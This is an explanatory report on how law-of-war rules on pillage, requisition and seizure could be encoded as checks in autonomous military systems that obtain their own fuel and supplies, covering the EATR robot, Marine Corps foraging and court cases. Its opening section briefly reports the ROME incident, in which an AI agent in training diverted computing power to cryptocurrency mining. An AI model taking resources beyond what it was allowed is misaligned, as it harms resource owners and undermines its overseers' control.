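# Encoding law-of-war limits on resource use into autonomous military systems

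## Military systems that obtain their own supplies

A resource-acquiring system is a military machine or software agent that finds and obtains supplies, such as fuel, electricity, water, timber, vehicles, data or computing power, without a person choosing each source. Armies have long taken some of their supplies from the land they moved through, and the law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, limits this practice. It forbids pillage, the unlawful taking of property, sets conditions on many other takings, and protects the environment. States wrote these rules for commanders and soldiers. To encode them in an autonomous system, lawyers and engineers have to restate them as checks that the system runs before it takes anything.

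A machine can obtain a resource in four ways. It can harvest energy or material from its surroundings, as a solar panel does. It can buy what it needs. It can take someone else's property, for instance by siphoning diesel from a parked truck. Or it can use someone else's network or computers, as in the civilian ROME incident, when an AI agent in training diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency.

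These categories overlap. A taking is any acquisition or use of a resource without the owner's free agreement, whether lawful or not. This includes unauthorised use of a server and a "purchase" from a shopkeeper who is afraid to refuse. Harvesting is also a taking when the thing harvested has an owner, as a woodpile usually does and sunlight does not. Engineers would call a drone that perched on a power line to recharge an energy harvester, but the current would belong to an electricity company.

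### The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot

The best-documented design for a military machine that obtains its own supplies is the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR. Robotic Technology Inc., the small American company that designed it, dates the concept to 2003 in *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the work under a programme for small businesses. Biodiesel Magazine's *Biomass robot project progresses* described it as an $850,000 project.

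Robotic Technology Inc. wanted to increase the endurance of ground robots, which have to stop for fuel, and it judged solar power too weak for most ground vehicles. According to its project overview, *EATR*, a robot that gathered its own fuel could carry out reconnaissance in the mountains of Afghanistan and Pakistan, search for underground bunkers or patrol remote borders. The robot would burn biomass, mainly plant matter. The overview also lists gasoline, diesel, kerosene, propane, coal and cooking oil as fuels to use "when suitable".

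To collect fuel, the system would first use sensors to distinguish wood, grass or paper from rock, metal or glass, and to locate the material. A robotic arm with a cutting tool, such as a circular saw, would then cut the material to size and lift it into a combustion chamber. Heat from the chamber would run an external combustion engine, which would charge a battery for the sensors, computers and arm. The designers planned to mount the system on a modified Humvee, but the engine would not have to drive the vehicle in the first demonstration.

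The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had spent three decades developing the control software, 4D/RCS. Robotic Technology Inc. described three levels of behaviour that it could support. At the simplest level, the robot moves towards vegetation it detects. With planning, it heads downhill in dry country to find wetter ground, which probably has more plants. At the highest level, it learns from coming across a dumpster by chance that dumpsters hold paper and cardboard, and it develops tactics for getting at them. A list of forbidden sources drawn up in advance would probably have left out dumpsters. Legal limits for a robot that can discover new kinds of source therefore also need to cover sources its designers never thought of.

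The project became famous after Cyclone Power Technologies, the Florida company developing the engine, announced in July 2009 that it had finished the first stage of its work. Truthdig's *Flesh Eating Robot Hoax Exposed* recounts that readers took "biomass" in the announcement to include corpses on a battlefield, and that Fox News, Fast Company and CNET repeated the idea without first checking with the companies. Jordan, in *Company Says No 'Flesh-Eating' Ground Drones*, quoted one headline as "Dawn of the corpse-eating robots?" DARPA wanted a correction, and Cyclone issued one on 16 July.

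Cyclone announced that its biomass-eating robot was "strictly vegetarian", in a statement quoted at length in *Don't Worry, the Biomass-Eating Robot Will be Vegetarian*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The company said that the engine ran on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips, and that desecration of the dead was "a war crime under Article 15 of the Geneva Conventions", which neither it nor DARPA would sanction. Cyclone did not specify which of the four 1949 Geneva Conventions it meant, but Article 15 of the First Convention requires the parties to a conflict to search for the dead and prevent their being despoiled.

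The same article also requires them to protect the wounded and sick against pillage, but nobody discussed property. Neither Cyclone's statement nor the designer's overview mentions who would own the wood, paper or gasoline. The lawyers who discussed the robot on Opinio Juris turned to past prosecutions for cannibalism. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* treated distinguishing biomass from everything else as the hard problem. Sensors can help a great deal with that, but ownership is not a physical property, and a fallen branch and a log from a farmer's winter store can look identical to a laser scanner.

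Cyclone coupled a compact biomass furnace to a steam generator and, by its own account, raised enough steam for a 16-horsepower, six-cylinder engine. According to Scientific American's *A Wandering, Plant-Eating Robot*, EATR was a stationary test platform at the University of Maryland by December 2010, and Robert Finkelstein, the president of Robotic Technology, expected a mobile, foraging model in 2012. A later retrospective, Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?*, concluded that, as far as its author knew, the developers had scrapped the plans. Robotic Technology Inc. still describes the project on its website as advancing towards commercial versions, but neither account describes a robot that drove around and fed itself.

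### Why armies want local supply

Military interest in local supply continued after EATR, and the US Marine Corps has made it part of its doctrine. Its plans for a war in the western Pacific place small units on scattered islands within range of enemy missiles. During the Balikatan exercise of spring 2026, one regiment had people at 17 locations in the Philippines (Defense News, *US Marines practice seizing remote islands in Philippine exercise*, 2026). Each location needs supplies. *An Everyman's Guide to Contested Logistics* (Jernigan, 2025) puts a Marine's need for drinking water at three gallons a day, so a hundred people need roughly 2,500 pounds of water daily, in addition to food, fuel and ammunition.

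Long supply lines can also reveal where troops are hiding, according to Marine Corps Times' *Butchering pigs, foraging water and fuel* (2022), and camouflage is wasted if large trucks keep arriving.

The Marine Corps' answer goes by the name "21st century foraging". The word is misleading. Peter Thermos and Angel Maldonado, two officers writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), defined it as "the local commercial procurement of non-standard logistics, supplies, and services", and their example is a Marine filling a tactical vehicle at a petrol station in Southeast Asia. General Eric Smith, then the Corps' assistant commandant, described the same practice in a talk that Seapower, a naval magazine, reported: a contracting officer pays a Filipino citizen for a vehicle, food or water. The magazine contrasted this with the nineteenth-century soldier who "requisitioned" a farmer's chickens, often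 by stealing them. (Requisition has a stricter legal meaning: a compulsory taking for an occupying army's needs, on a commander's authority and against payment or a receipt.)

In October 2020 a Marine logistics regiment had trouble buying fuel and repair parts around Camp Fuji in Japan. The fuel purchase never took place, which Thermos and Maldonado blamed on regulations, long lead times and old ways of thinking. At one Caterpillar dealer, the Marines could not overcome the language barrier with Google Translate. A second dealer accepted only cash, and the Marines had brought a government purchase card. The unit's contracting specialists at first believed that their legal authority to buy did not cover exercises in Japan, and a long review was needed to establish that it did. Software that buys supplies would face the same obstacles, including the need for someone with legal authority to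 take responsibility for each order.

Local markets also have limited supplies. *Assessment of the Indo-Pacific Command Area of Responsibility Commercial Support Environment* (Garay-Perez and Beltran, 2025) analysed US federal contracting data and found that commerce in the Philippines could support Marines near the main hubs but could not by itself sustain dispersed forces under pressure. Vendors were scarce in the remote areas where such forces may have to operate. A unit or machine that can buy supplies in Manila may find no sellers on an outlying island, where the incentive to take whatever is lying about will be greatest.

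Marine Corps doctrine already covers taking supplies as well as buying them. In its section on supply, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tentative Manual for Expeditionary Advanced Base Operations* (2023) recommends contracts, small purchases by field ordering officers, and support agreements with allies. It advises planners to consult the host government and consider civilians, so that military buying does not damage the local economy. But one sentence on fuel recommends the ability to buy locally "or forage adversary or abandoned fuel sources". That sentence does not distinguish between fuel captured from an enemy army and fuel left behind by a fleeing family. The two are legally very different, and people do not give up ownership of their property by fleeing. Jernigan, a retired Marine, likewise counts both capturing enemy equipment and recovering equipment left by displaced residents as scavenging.

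He cites the Falklands War of 1982 as an example of successful improvisation, in which British troops used farmers' tractors to cross bogs. He does not say whether the farmers agreed, so it is unclear whether the troops borrowed the tractors or took them.

### What machines do now

Supply robots have become ordinary equipment since EATR, especially in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026 and more than 30,000 in October (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). They bring ammunition, water and food to the front and carry wounded soldiers back (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Robots at work*, 2026). Typical loads are 200 to 300 kilograms (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Machines instead of people*, 2026). Ukraine's declared goal is for robots to handle all frontline logistics (Euromaidan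 Press, *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics*, 2026).

Russia also uses ground robots to carry supplies. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that the losses have pushed Russian troops and armour back into supply runs. The Ukrainian General Staff's separate count for the whole period since 2022 is 3,213, lower than the 4,000 claimed for 2026 alone. According to Jernigan, the US Marine Corps has more than 60 uncrewed aircraft for resupply and is still experimenting with autonomous low-profile boats.

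All these machines carry supplies that their own side already has. They show that a robot can move goods under fire, which removes one of the obstacles that EATR faced. Humans still find the sources and decide to use them.

Ukrainian units order equipment through online marketplaces. According to Euromaidan Press, one marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, had supplied 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million by mid-May 2026. Soldiers chose the items themselves, and the software handled the orders. *1st MLG Conducts Expeditionary Contracting Training Exercise 26* (Moore, 2026) describes a January 2026 exercise in the United States in which Marines practised buying goods and services under time pressure, with evaluators playing the vendors. People do the buying in both accounts, but commercial software agents can place orders without step-by-step approval, so a military version is an obvious next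 step.

Energy harvesting is most advanced in the air. Solar-powered aircraft can stay up for weeks, and they raise no question of property because nobody owns sunlight. Harvesting on the ground, from wood, fuel tanks and power lines, has not visibly advanced beyond the test platform in Maryland. A machine that chooses for itself among resources that may belong to other people is therefore still a proposal, although its main components exist separately.

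### The law of war in outline

The law of war binds states and, in civil wars, organised armed groups. It also makes individuals criminally responsible for serious violations. When a state fields a robot, the legal duties fall on that state and on the people who command and use the robot, not on the robot itself.

The applicable rules depend first on the kind of conflict. An international armed conflict is a war between states. The fullest set of treaties applies to it, above all the Hague Regulations of 1907 on land warfare and the four Geneva Conventions. A non-international armed conflict is a war between a state and an organised armed group, or among such groups. Far fewer treaty rules apply to it, and they provide little guidance on how an army may lawfully acquire property.

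Occupation is a foreign army's effective control of enemy territory without the sovereign's consent. It arises only in international armed conflict, and it gives the occupying army certain powers over property and duties towards the population.

Military necessity allows measures that are needed to defeat the enemy and that the law of war does not prohibit. It does not by itself override a prohibition, even when a system has run out of fuel. Some rules contain their own exception for necessity. The Hague Regulations, for example, forbid the seizure of enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The ban on pillage has no such exception, so a single "necessity" setting that let a machine override every rule would be inconsistent with the law.

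Treaty rules bind the states that have joined the treaty, while customary rules, which arise from general state practice accepted as law, bind states whether or not they have signed anything. The United States, for example, has not ratified Additional Protocol I of 1977, a major treaty on international armed conflict, so its provisions bind the United States only where they also reflect custom. Two allies may therefore need different rule sets for the same model of robot.

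The rules for obtaining a drum of diesel depend on who owns it and the circumstances, even though the drum looks the same to a camera in each case. In a Philippine market in peacetime, it is merchandise, and the law of the host country and its agreements with the visiting force govern the sale. In a captured enemy army depot, it is booty of war, which passes to the capturing state without payment. In a farmer's barn in occupied territory, the army may requisition it, but only under conditions that include a commander's authority. If the farmer's country is in a civil war, the treaties still forbid pillage but provide no matching procedure for requisition, and national law becomes much more important.

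Most published work on lawful autonomy concerns targeting, the choice of whom and what to attack, so methods for controlling what a machine takes largely have to be adapted from that work. Lawyers must first distinguish pillage from lawful taking and set out the conditions for taking private goods, military equipment, public property, natural resources and data, along with the limits that protect the environment and civilian survival. Engineers then encode these rules in a constraint layer, which checks each proposed taking and can block it. Testers try to make the system break the rules. Before the state adopts the system, its lawyers review whether it can be used lawfully. Once the system is in the field, auditors need records of what it took, from whom and on whose authority, so that owners can be paid or get their property back and investigators can trace an unlawful taking to the people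 responsible.

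## Telling pillage from lawful taking

A constraint layer needs a definition of pillage to block it, but the treaties that forbid pillage do not define it. Article 28 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbids the pillage of a town or place, "even when taken by assault", and Article 47 repeats the ban for occupied territory. The only sentence on pillage in Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians, is "Pillage is prohibited."

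These provisions apply to international armed conflicts. In non-international ones, Article 4(2)(g) of Additional Protocol II of 1977 forbids pillage against people who take no direct part in the fighting or have stopped doing so. *Rule 52. Pillage*, part of a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes that custom forbids pillage in both kinds of conflict and reports no official practice to the contrary.

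According to the ICRC's 1958 commentary on Article 33, the ban covers both looting by individual soldiers and pillage organised by an army, but leaves the rights of requisition and seizure intact. A 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol II added that the ban protects state as well as private property, and that nobody may issue orders authorising pillage. A commander therefore cannot make pillage lawful by approving it in a robot's mission settings. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) introduced the ICRC's updated commentary on the Fourth Convention, which lawyers writing a specification today should consult.

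### The elements of the crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes pillage a war crime in international armed conflicts under Article 8(2)(b)(xvi) and in non-international ones under Article 8(2)(e)(v). A companion document, the Elements of Crimes, sets out what prosecutors have to prove:

1. The perpetrator appropriated an item of property.
2. In doing so, the perpetrator meant to deprive the owner and to obtain the property for private or personal use.
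3. The owner did not consent.
4. The conduct took place in the context of an armed conflict and was associated with it.
5. The perpetrator knew the facts that established the existence of the conflict.

Appropriation means taking something that belongs to someone else. The Court's trial judges have held that it requires neither violence nor a large scale, according to *For private or personal use* (2021), an article on the crime in the International Review of the Red Cross. A passage collected by the Case Matrix Network, a legal research service, records that after the Second World War, French military tribunals treated isolated thefts of modest value as war crimes. The owner need not belong to the enemy side. If a robot pumped someone else's diesel into its own tank, that would count as appropriation, however few litres it took.

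Buying can also be a form of appropriation. Stewart (2011), in *Corporate War Crimes*, a manual for prosecutors, counted at least 26 pillage cases that involved receiving stolen property. In one, a court convicted Willi Buch for buying, at an auction, silverware that German authorities had illegally requisitioned in occupied France. Paying a militia for looted diesel could expose a purchasing agent's operators to the same charge. To clear a purchase, the agent therefore needs some check on where the seller got the goods as well as a record of payment.

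Intent to deprive means intending to prevent the owner from having or using the property. Burning fuel deprives its owner of it permanently. A machine has no criminal intent, so prosecutors would have to show that a person who commanded, programmed or used the machine had the intent.

Judges may infer a lack of consent from the owner's absence or from coercive circumstances. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, they did so partly because attackers had emptied houses while the owners were away. This reasoning is directly relevant to the US Marine Corps' advice to forage "abandoned" fuel. In a war zone, an owner's absence is evidence that they did not consent, so software that classed unattended property as free to take would be treating evidence against consent as permission. Leaving money on the dashboard of a parked truck would not establish the owner's consent either.

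Pillage differs from ordinary theft in its link to an armed conflict. The appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the conflict must at least have played a substantial part in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit the crime, or in its manner or purpose, though it need not have caused the crime. The taking need not happen near the fighting. A robot that siphoned fuel during a peacetime exercise would raise a question of theft under national law, but not of pillage.

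### What the Court has counted as private use

The words "private or personal use" do not appear in the older treaties. They were added to the text during negotiations in 1999 and 2000, when states had trouble separating pillage from other property crimes. An ICRC draft of July 1999 excluded lawful requisition, seizure and war booty, and offered "unjustified gain" as one possible form of the required intent. That December, the negotiators agreed on a draft that covered takings "not justified by military necessity". The final text of November 2000 made private use part of the definition and moved military necessity to a footnote, which reads "appropriations justified by military necessity cannot constitute the crime of pillaging".

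The Court's judges have read "personal" use as use by the perpetrator and "private" use as use by another person or entity. They have also refused to treat the footnote as an exception to the ban on pillage, and prosecutors do not have to disprove military necessity. In their view, a taking justified by military necessity serves the war effort and so is not for private use.

In the Katanga judgment of 2014, the International Criminal Court found that fighters had acted for personal gain even where they took only food. The case concerned an attack on the village of Bogoro in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 24 February 2003 (*Summary of Trial Chamber II's Judgment of 7 March 2014*, 2014). The attackers took livestock and food, but mainly roofing sheets, furniture and personal belongings. Katanga, the defendant, testified that the fighters had no salary and that pillage was a form of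 pay. The judges convicted him as an accessory and sentenced him to ten years for pillage, within a joint sentence of twelve.

The 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander, is more relevant to autonomous systems because his soldiers had also taken things an army can use. The judges could not conclude that the soldiers had taken vehicles and medical equipment for private use, because these could serve a military purpose and there was no evidence of how the soldiers had used them. They did conclude that the soldiers had taken beds, mattresses, television sets, clothing, livestock, roofing sheets and gold for private use, which had no "inherently military purpose". Ntaganda received twelve years for pillage within a joint sentence of thirty, and the appeals judges confirmed his conviction in 2021.

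Neither case settled what happens when an army takes property for military purposes but without a legal justification. On appeal, lawyers for Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose soldiers had looted in the Central African Republic, argued that a taking connected with any military purpose could not be for private use. Two dissenting judges rejected the argument, but the majority acquitted him in 2018 on other grounds without ruling on it. In 2025 the Court convicted Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Darfur, holding him responsible for ordering pillaging among many other crimes, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Truth, Justice and Dignity*. Prosecutors still charge pillage, but the cases have mostly concerned household goods and food, not industrial or military supply.

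### The case for a wider crime

Other tribunals have not required private use. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Hadžihasanović and Kubura case that the law does not allow "arbitrary and unjustified pillage for army purposes". In Sierra Leone, an international court set up after the civil war called the private-use requirement "unduly restrictive" in one trial judgment and "an unwarranted restriction" in another, quoted by the Case Matrix Network. The court was not consistent, however. On appeal in the second case, it used a footnote to distinguish seizure, which is for public purposes, from pillage, which is for private ones.

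Stewart relied heavily on the trials of German industrialists and officials after the Second World War. The charges often used the words "plunder" and "spoliation", which the tribunals treated as names for the same offence. Several of the cases concerned fuel and raw materials:

- Walther Funk helped to manage the Continental Oil Company, which exploited crude oil across occupied Europe in conjunction with the German army. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found him personally culpable.
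- Paul Pleiger managed a company that worked Polish coal mines under a "trusteeship" from the German government. Output exceeded 50,000 tons a year. The later American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him, since the government had no authority to seize the mines and so could not pass on a right to work them.
- Hermann Roechling's firm bought scrap metal and other seized "Booty Goods" from a German state trading company. A French tribunal convicted him as a receiver of looted property and rejected his defence that Germany had annexed the French territory.
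- Directors of the chemical company IG Farben acquired the land, buildings and machinery of the Boruta factory from the German economics ministry, which had seized them.
- The steel and arms firm Krupp bought an office in Paris from an administrator whom the authorities had put in charge of the Jewish-owned Société Bacri Frères.

The American tribunal convicted representatives of both IG Farben and Krupp, and its IG Farben judgment set out a general test. A private person or company that exploits an occupation to acquire private property against the owner's will breaks international law unless a provision of the Hague Regulations expressly justifies the acquisition. Lawfulness therefore depends on the owner's consent or, failing that, a specific legal permission, regardless of the taker's purpose.

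These convictions are strong evidence that organised, government-backed plunder is a crime. They are weaker evidence on whether pillage requires private use, because most of the companies were acquiring assets for themselves, and the International Criminal Court's judges would probably count a company's gain as private use. A 1956 judgment from Singapore addresses official use more directly. In it, a judge described the Japanese forces' wartime seizure and exploitation of an oil company's stocks as "economic plunder of private property", but the case arose from a claim involving a war damage commission, not a criminal trial.

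Stewart also objected to the footnote on military necessity. The delegates who negotiated the Hague Regulations had considered and rejected necessity as a justification for pillage, because the rules on requisition and seizure already accounted for the needs of armies. Allowing necessity to excuse pillage as well would count those needs twice. He therefore kept the Court's other elements but replaced the private-use element with the exceptions in the Hague Regulations.

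### The case for the narrow definition

Many states still define pillage by private use. In *Cyber Pillage*, Greulich and Jensen (2020) collected definitions from military manuals and concluded that governments see pillage as a narrow prohibition. The American manual refers to "private or personal use", the Danish one to "private gain", and the Canadian and Norwegian ones to private purposes. Manuals are good evidence of what states think they have agreed to, but these definitions are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. The British manual, which Greulich and Jensen grouped with the others, refers to "unjustified gain", which can include gain by an army as well as by a soldier.

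A principle of criminal justice also supports the narrow view. Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A soldier who took a truck for his unit could fairly object to being convicted of a crime whose published elements require private use. But under Article 9, the Elements of Crimes only assist the Court. *For private or personal use* argues that judges could already disregard the requirement because it is inconsistent with the established law of war, though the Court has not done so.

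D'Aspremont (2013), in *Towards an International Law of Brigandage*, criticised the wider literature on wartime exploitation of natural resources, to which Stewart's manual belongs. The Hague and Geneva Conventions contain very little on the subject, and he described how scholars had filled the gap with creative readings, which he called "interpretative engineering". In his account, they had let their search for a fairer framework shape their method. Such readings can lead to just results without reflecting what states agreed to.

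This objection affects some of Stewart's proposals more than others. His rejection of the private-use requirement is based on court judgments, many of which predate the Rome Statute. But he goes well beyond old precedents about silverware and scrap metal when he extends pillage to every company in a supply chain that knowingly buys looted minerals. The earlier judgments make the wider definition, which does not require private use, more likely to reflect customary law, but prosecutors at the International Criminal Court will probably still have to prove private use.

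### A robot that takes fuel for its own mission

None of these courts or writers considered a machine that supplies itself. Suppose a reconnaissance robot runs low on fuel in occupied territory, finds a farmer's parked truck, siphons forty litres of diesel and continues its patrol. No commander has approved the taking, and the farmer is not there. The robot has appropriated property without consent, in close connection with an armed conflict. If the people who deployed the robot meant it to refuel this way, prosecutors could also argue that those people intended to deprive owners of their fuel.

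The robot has no private needs and burned the diesel on a military task, so the element of private use is missing. Its records might prove this, which would remove the doubt that the Ntaganda judges had about the vehicles. The Katanga judges treated even stolen food as personal gain, although food also sustains a fighter. A hungry soldier who steals a goat may therefore commit pillage under the Court's elements, but if a robot takes fuel from a truck for the same operation, probably nobody has committed the crime.

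The result changes with the definition and with the facts:

| Taking | If pillage requires private use | If pillage is any unjustified taking | Position under other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot siphons the farmer's diesel for its patrol, without authority | Probably not pillage | Pillage | Unlawful |
| An operator uses the robot to collect diesel and sells it | Pillage | Pillage | Unlawful |
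| The occupying army properly requisitions the diesel | Not pillage | Not pillage | Lawful if the army meets the conditions |
| The robot refuels from a captured enemy army depot | Not pillage | Not pillage | Lawful as booty of war |

The two definitions differ on whether taking the farmer's diesel is pillage, but the taking is unlawful under either. Article 46 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupying army to respect private property and forbids it to confiscate any. Article 52 allows requisitions, but the robot had no authority from the local commander and left neither payment nor a receipt. Under Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention, to which the Regulations are attached, the state is liable to pay compensation for violations. Soldiers can also face national charges. According to the Canadian manual quoted by Greulich and Jensen, pillage is theft and therefore an offence under the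 forces' disciplinary code.

The people responsible could also face a different charge at the International Criminal Court. Articles 8(2)(b)(xiii) and 8(2)(e)(xii) of the Rome Statute make it a crime to seize an adversary's property unless the necessities of the conflict imperatively demand it. Prosecutors need not prove that the property was taken for private use, but they must prove that necessity was absent. In a case about the destruction of property, the judges accepted necessity only where the perpetrator had no other option. A robot had other options if it could have returned to base, waited for a delivery or bought fuel.

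Extensive appropriation carried out unlawfully and wantonly is a separate crime and a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions. Taking forty litres of fuel would not be extensive enough, but a large fleet running the same permissive software might empty the fuel tanks of a whole district.

These crimes still leave a gap, because the crime of seizing an adversary's property does not cover the property of a friendly civilian or a neutral foreigner. Pillage has no such limit, but its narrow definition could leave the Court with no suitable charge if the truck belonged to an ally's citizen and the robot used the diesel for its mission. National law and any agreement between the two governments would still apply.

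In Sierra Leone's civil war, a rebel leader argued that the Hague Regulations entitled his forces to take property. The judges called the argument "misconceived" because those rights belong to occupying powers in international conflicts. Stewart nevertheless advised prosecutors to assume that the Hague exceptions apply in civil wars too, "as a matter of caution rather than law". This is the cautious assumption for prosecutors because their case would then succeed even if the exceptions applied. A cautious designer would assume that the exceptions do not apply, so that any taking by the system would be lawful without them.

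Running out of fuel does not excuse unlawful taking either. Criminal law recognises a defence of necessity, separate from military necessity, for people who take property in desperate circumstances. The Yugoslavia tribunal would allow it only if there was a real and imminent threat of severe and irreparable harm to life, there was no other way to avoid that harm, the taking was proportionate, and the taker had not brought about the situation. The judges in Katanga endorsed that reasoning but rejected the defence on the facts because they found no threat comparable to a famine. Losing a robot does not in itself threaten anyone's life. The defence would be stronger if the robot were stranded with a wounded soldier aboard, unless the person pleading necessity had knowingly sent it out with too little fuel. Even if the defence succeeded, it would only protect that person from punishment, and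 the taking would remain unlawful.

A specification that copied the Court's elements would fail in the most common case, a robot taking fuel to power itself. That use is never private, so a constraint layer that blocked only takings for private use would never prevent it. The layer would block little except theft by operators for themselves. Courts apply the elements afterwards to decide whether a person deserves punishment, and they leave out much that the law forbids.

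The test from the IG Farben judgment adapts better to software, although the tribunal wrote it for private parties in occupied territory. The constraint layer would block every taking unless it could identify a specific legal basis, such as requisition or booty of war, and confirm that its conditions were met. If the system proposed to buy the property instead, it would have to confirm that the owner genuinely consented. The mission's need for the property would not itself be a legal basis. This rule works whichever side is right about private use, and it does not require the machine to judge anyone's motives. Its drawback is that a robot that cannot establish who owns a fuel drum will sometimes leave fuel that it could lawfully have used. The opposite error, taking fuel unlawfully, would harm the farmer who owned it.

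## Requisitioning private goods and seizing military equipment

A constraint layer that blocks any taking that lacks a specific legal basis needs a list of valid bases. For movable goods such as fuel, food, vehicles and radios, most of these come from the Hague Regulations, the annex to *Hague Convention IV* (1907).

| Legal basis | Goods it covers | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition in occupied territory (Article 52) | Private and municipal goods that the occupying army needs | Cash, or a receipt and prompt payment |
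| Seizure of state property in occupied territory (Article 53) | State-owned movables with a military use | Nothing |
| Seizure of private equipment in occupied territory (Article 53) | Transport, communications equipment, arms and munitions | Return of the goods, and compensation when peace is made |
| Booty of war | Enemy military equipment captured on the battlefield | Nothing |

The rules on requisition and seizure are limits on, or exceptions to, a general protection of property. Article 46 forbids an occupying army to confiscate private property. Santerre's *From Confiscation to Contingency Contracting* (1989) defines confiscation as permanent appropriation without payment. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (2019) extends the ban to temporarily depriving owners of the use of their property, if the army exploits its power over them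 and has neither their consent nor legal authority. A robot that ran a household's generator overnight could therefore violate Article 46 even if it left the generator undamaged.

### Requisition under Article 52

An army may requisition goods only for "the needs of the army of occupation". Delegates at the 1907 conference tried and failed to replace this vague phrase with a more precise one. The army need not show that the goods are indispensable. The American handbook lists fuel, food, clothing, building materials, machinery, tools and vehicles among the things it may requisition.

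Requisitions must, however, serve the needs of the occupying force. *No Purchase, No Requisition, No Seizure*, a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, examined reports that Russian forces had acquired grain from farmers in occupied southern Ukraine, allegedly more than 400,000 tons, and were shipping it to Russia and other countries. It concluded that these were not lawful requisitions, because an occupier may not requisition goods to feed its population at home, supply troops stationed at home or sell at a profit. It cited a post-war Nuremberg tribunal's reasoning that such takings strengthen the occupier's wider war effort and make the inhabitants support a war against their own country.

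The same reasoning applies to machines. A robot that patrols the occupied district clearly serves the army of occupation. It is harder to justify requisitioning fuel for a long-range drone that lands there only to refuel for an attack on a distant front. The constraint layer would therefore need data on what the fuel is for as well as how much the machine needs.

Article 52 also covers services, which must not oblige inhabitants to take part in military operations against their own country, so a robot could not lawfully make a local mechanic repair its gun for use against the mechanic's own army.

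Requisitions must be in proportion to the resources of the country. The Regulations set no percentage, and the condition concerns the total burden, which a single machine cannot measure. Forty litres of diesel is a small demand on a farm with a full tank, but fifty robots might each demand that much in the same week. To apply the condition, the army would need a shared tally of everything its soldiers and machines had taken in the area, and an estimate of what remained.

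The demand must also rest on the authority of "the commander in the locality occupied". Article 51 is stricter about levies of money, which must be collected under a written order and on the responsibility of a commander-in-chief. Under Article 52, a less senior officer can authorize the demand in any form, but that officer must be in charge of the locality.

Finally, the army must pay in cash as far as possible. If it cannot, it must give a receipt and pay the amount due as soon as possible. According to the handbook, the two sides should agree on the price if they can, and otherwise the military authorities set it. The army may use force to carry out a requisition, but only as much as it needs to secure the goods.

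A receipt for requisitioned property is of little use to the owner unless an office will pay it. Santerre found that the US Army of the 1980s had no contracting mechanism to pay for requisitions, except by approving them afterwards as "unauthorized commitments". Even if a robot issued correct receipts for such an army, the owners would hold claims that nobody had a budget to settle.

An army can avoid these conditions by buying goods, but only if the owner is free to refuse. In the Ukrainian case, Russian troops reportedly pressured some farmers into selling at well below market rates. Völkerrechtsblog did not count these as purchases. The same problem arises when an agent buys supplies in an occupied town, because the shopkeeper knows that the army controls the town. Unless the agent can show that the seller could safely have refused, the army should treat the deal as a requisition and meet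 all the conditions of Article 52.

### Food, medicine and hospital stores

Article 55 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 adds limits for "foodstuffs, articles or medical supplies". An occupier may requisition them only for its occupation forces and administrative staff, and only after taking the civilian population's needs into account. It must pay fair value for what it takes. It must also, to the fullest extent of its means, ensure that the population has food and medical supplies, and bring them in if local resources fall short. An army that requisitioned too much food might therefore have to replace it.

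How much weight an occupier must give civilians' needs is debatable. Völkerrechtsblog follows scholars who give those needs priority over the occupier's interests. The American handbook requires only that the army has "considered" them, which is closer to the treaty's wording but would let a commander go ahead with a requisition after considering that it would cause hunger. The priority reading fits better with the duty to feed the population, because an occupier that knowingly causes a shortage it must then relieve has hardly taken civilian requirements into account.

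The word "articles" is vague, and the handbook interprets it as articles necessary to support life. On that reading, diesel in a contractor's yard is an ordinary commodity, but it may come under Article 55 when it runs a village's only water pump. A robot could not distinguish these cases by reading the label on the drum.

Hospitals have stronger protection. Under Article 57, an occupier may requisition a civilian hospital only temporarily and only when urgently necessary to care for its military wounded and sick. It must also make timely arrangements for the existing patients and for civilians who will need a hospital. It may not requisition a hospital's material and stores as long as the civilian population needs them. The 1949 conference rejected a complete ban on taking hospital stores because delegates doubted that armies would respect it.

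The fuel for a hospital's emergency generator almost certainly counts as part of its stores. Additional Protocol I goes further for the states it binds. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, Article 14 protects all civilian medical units, including mobile ones, and their equipment, supplies and staff. An occupier may requisition these resources only for the adequate and immediate medical treatment of its own wounded and sick or of prisoners of war, and only while that need lasts. A reconnaissance robot could never meet this test. The simplest safe rule for a robot that supplies itself is never to take anything from a medical site.

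Aid deliveries need a similar rule. Article 60 of the Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupier divert relief consignments only when doing so is urgently necessary, serves the interests of the local population and has the consent of the Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after one side's interests. Diverting aid to refuel a military machine does not meet these conditions.

### Seizure under Article 53

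An occupying army may take state-owned cash, arms depots, means of transport, stores and supplies, and any other state-owned movables that it could use for military operations. Diesel in a state railway's depot clearly qualifies. According to the American handbook, the army owes the occupied state no compensation for this property. State-owned movables without a military use remain protected, but Gerhard von Glahn, a scholar of occupation quoted in *The interrelation of the law of occupation and economic, social and cultural rights* (2009), wrote that the technology of modern war leaves little that an occupier could not seize as useful for war.

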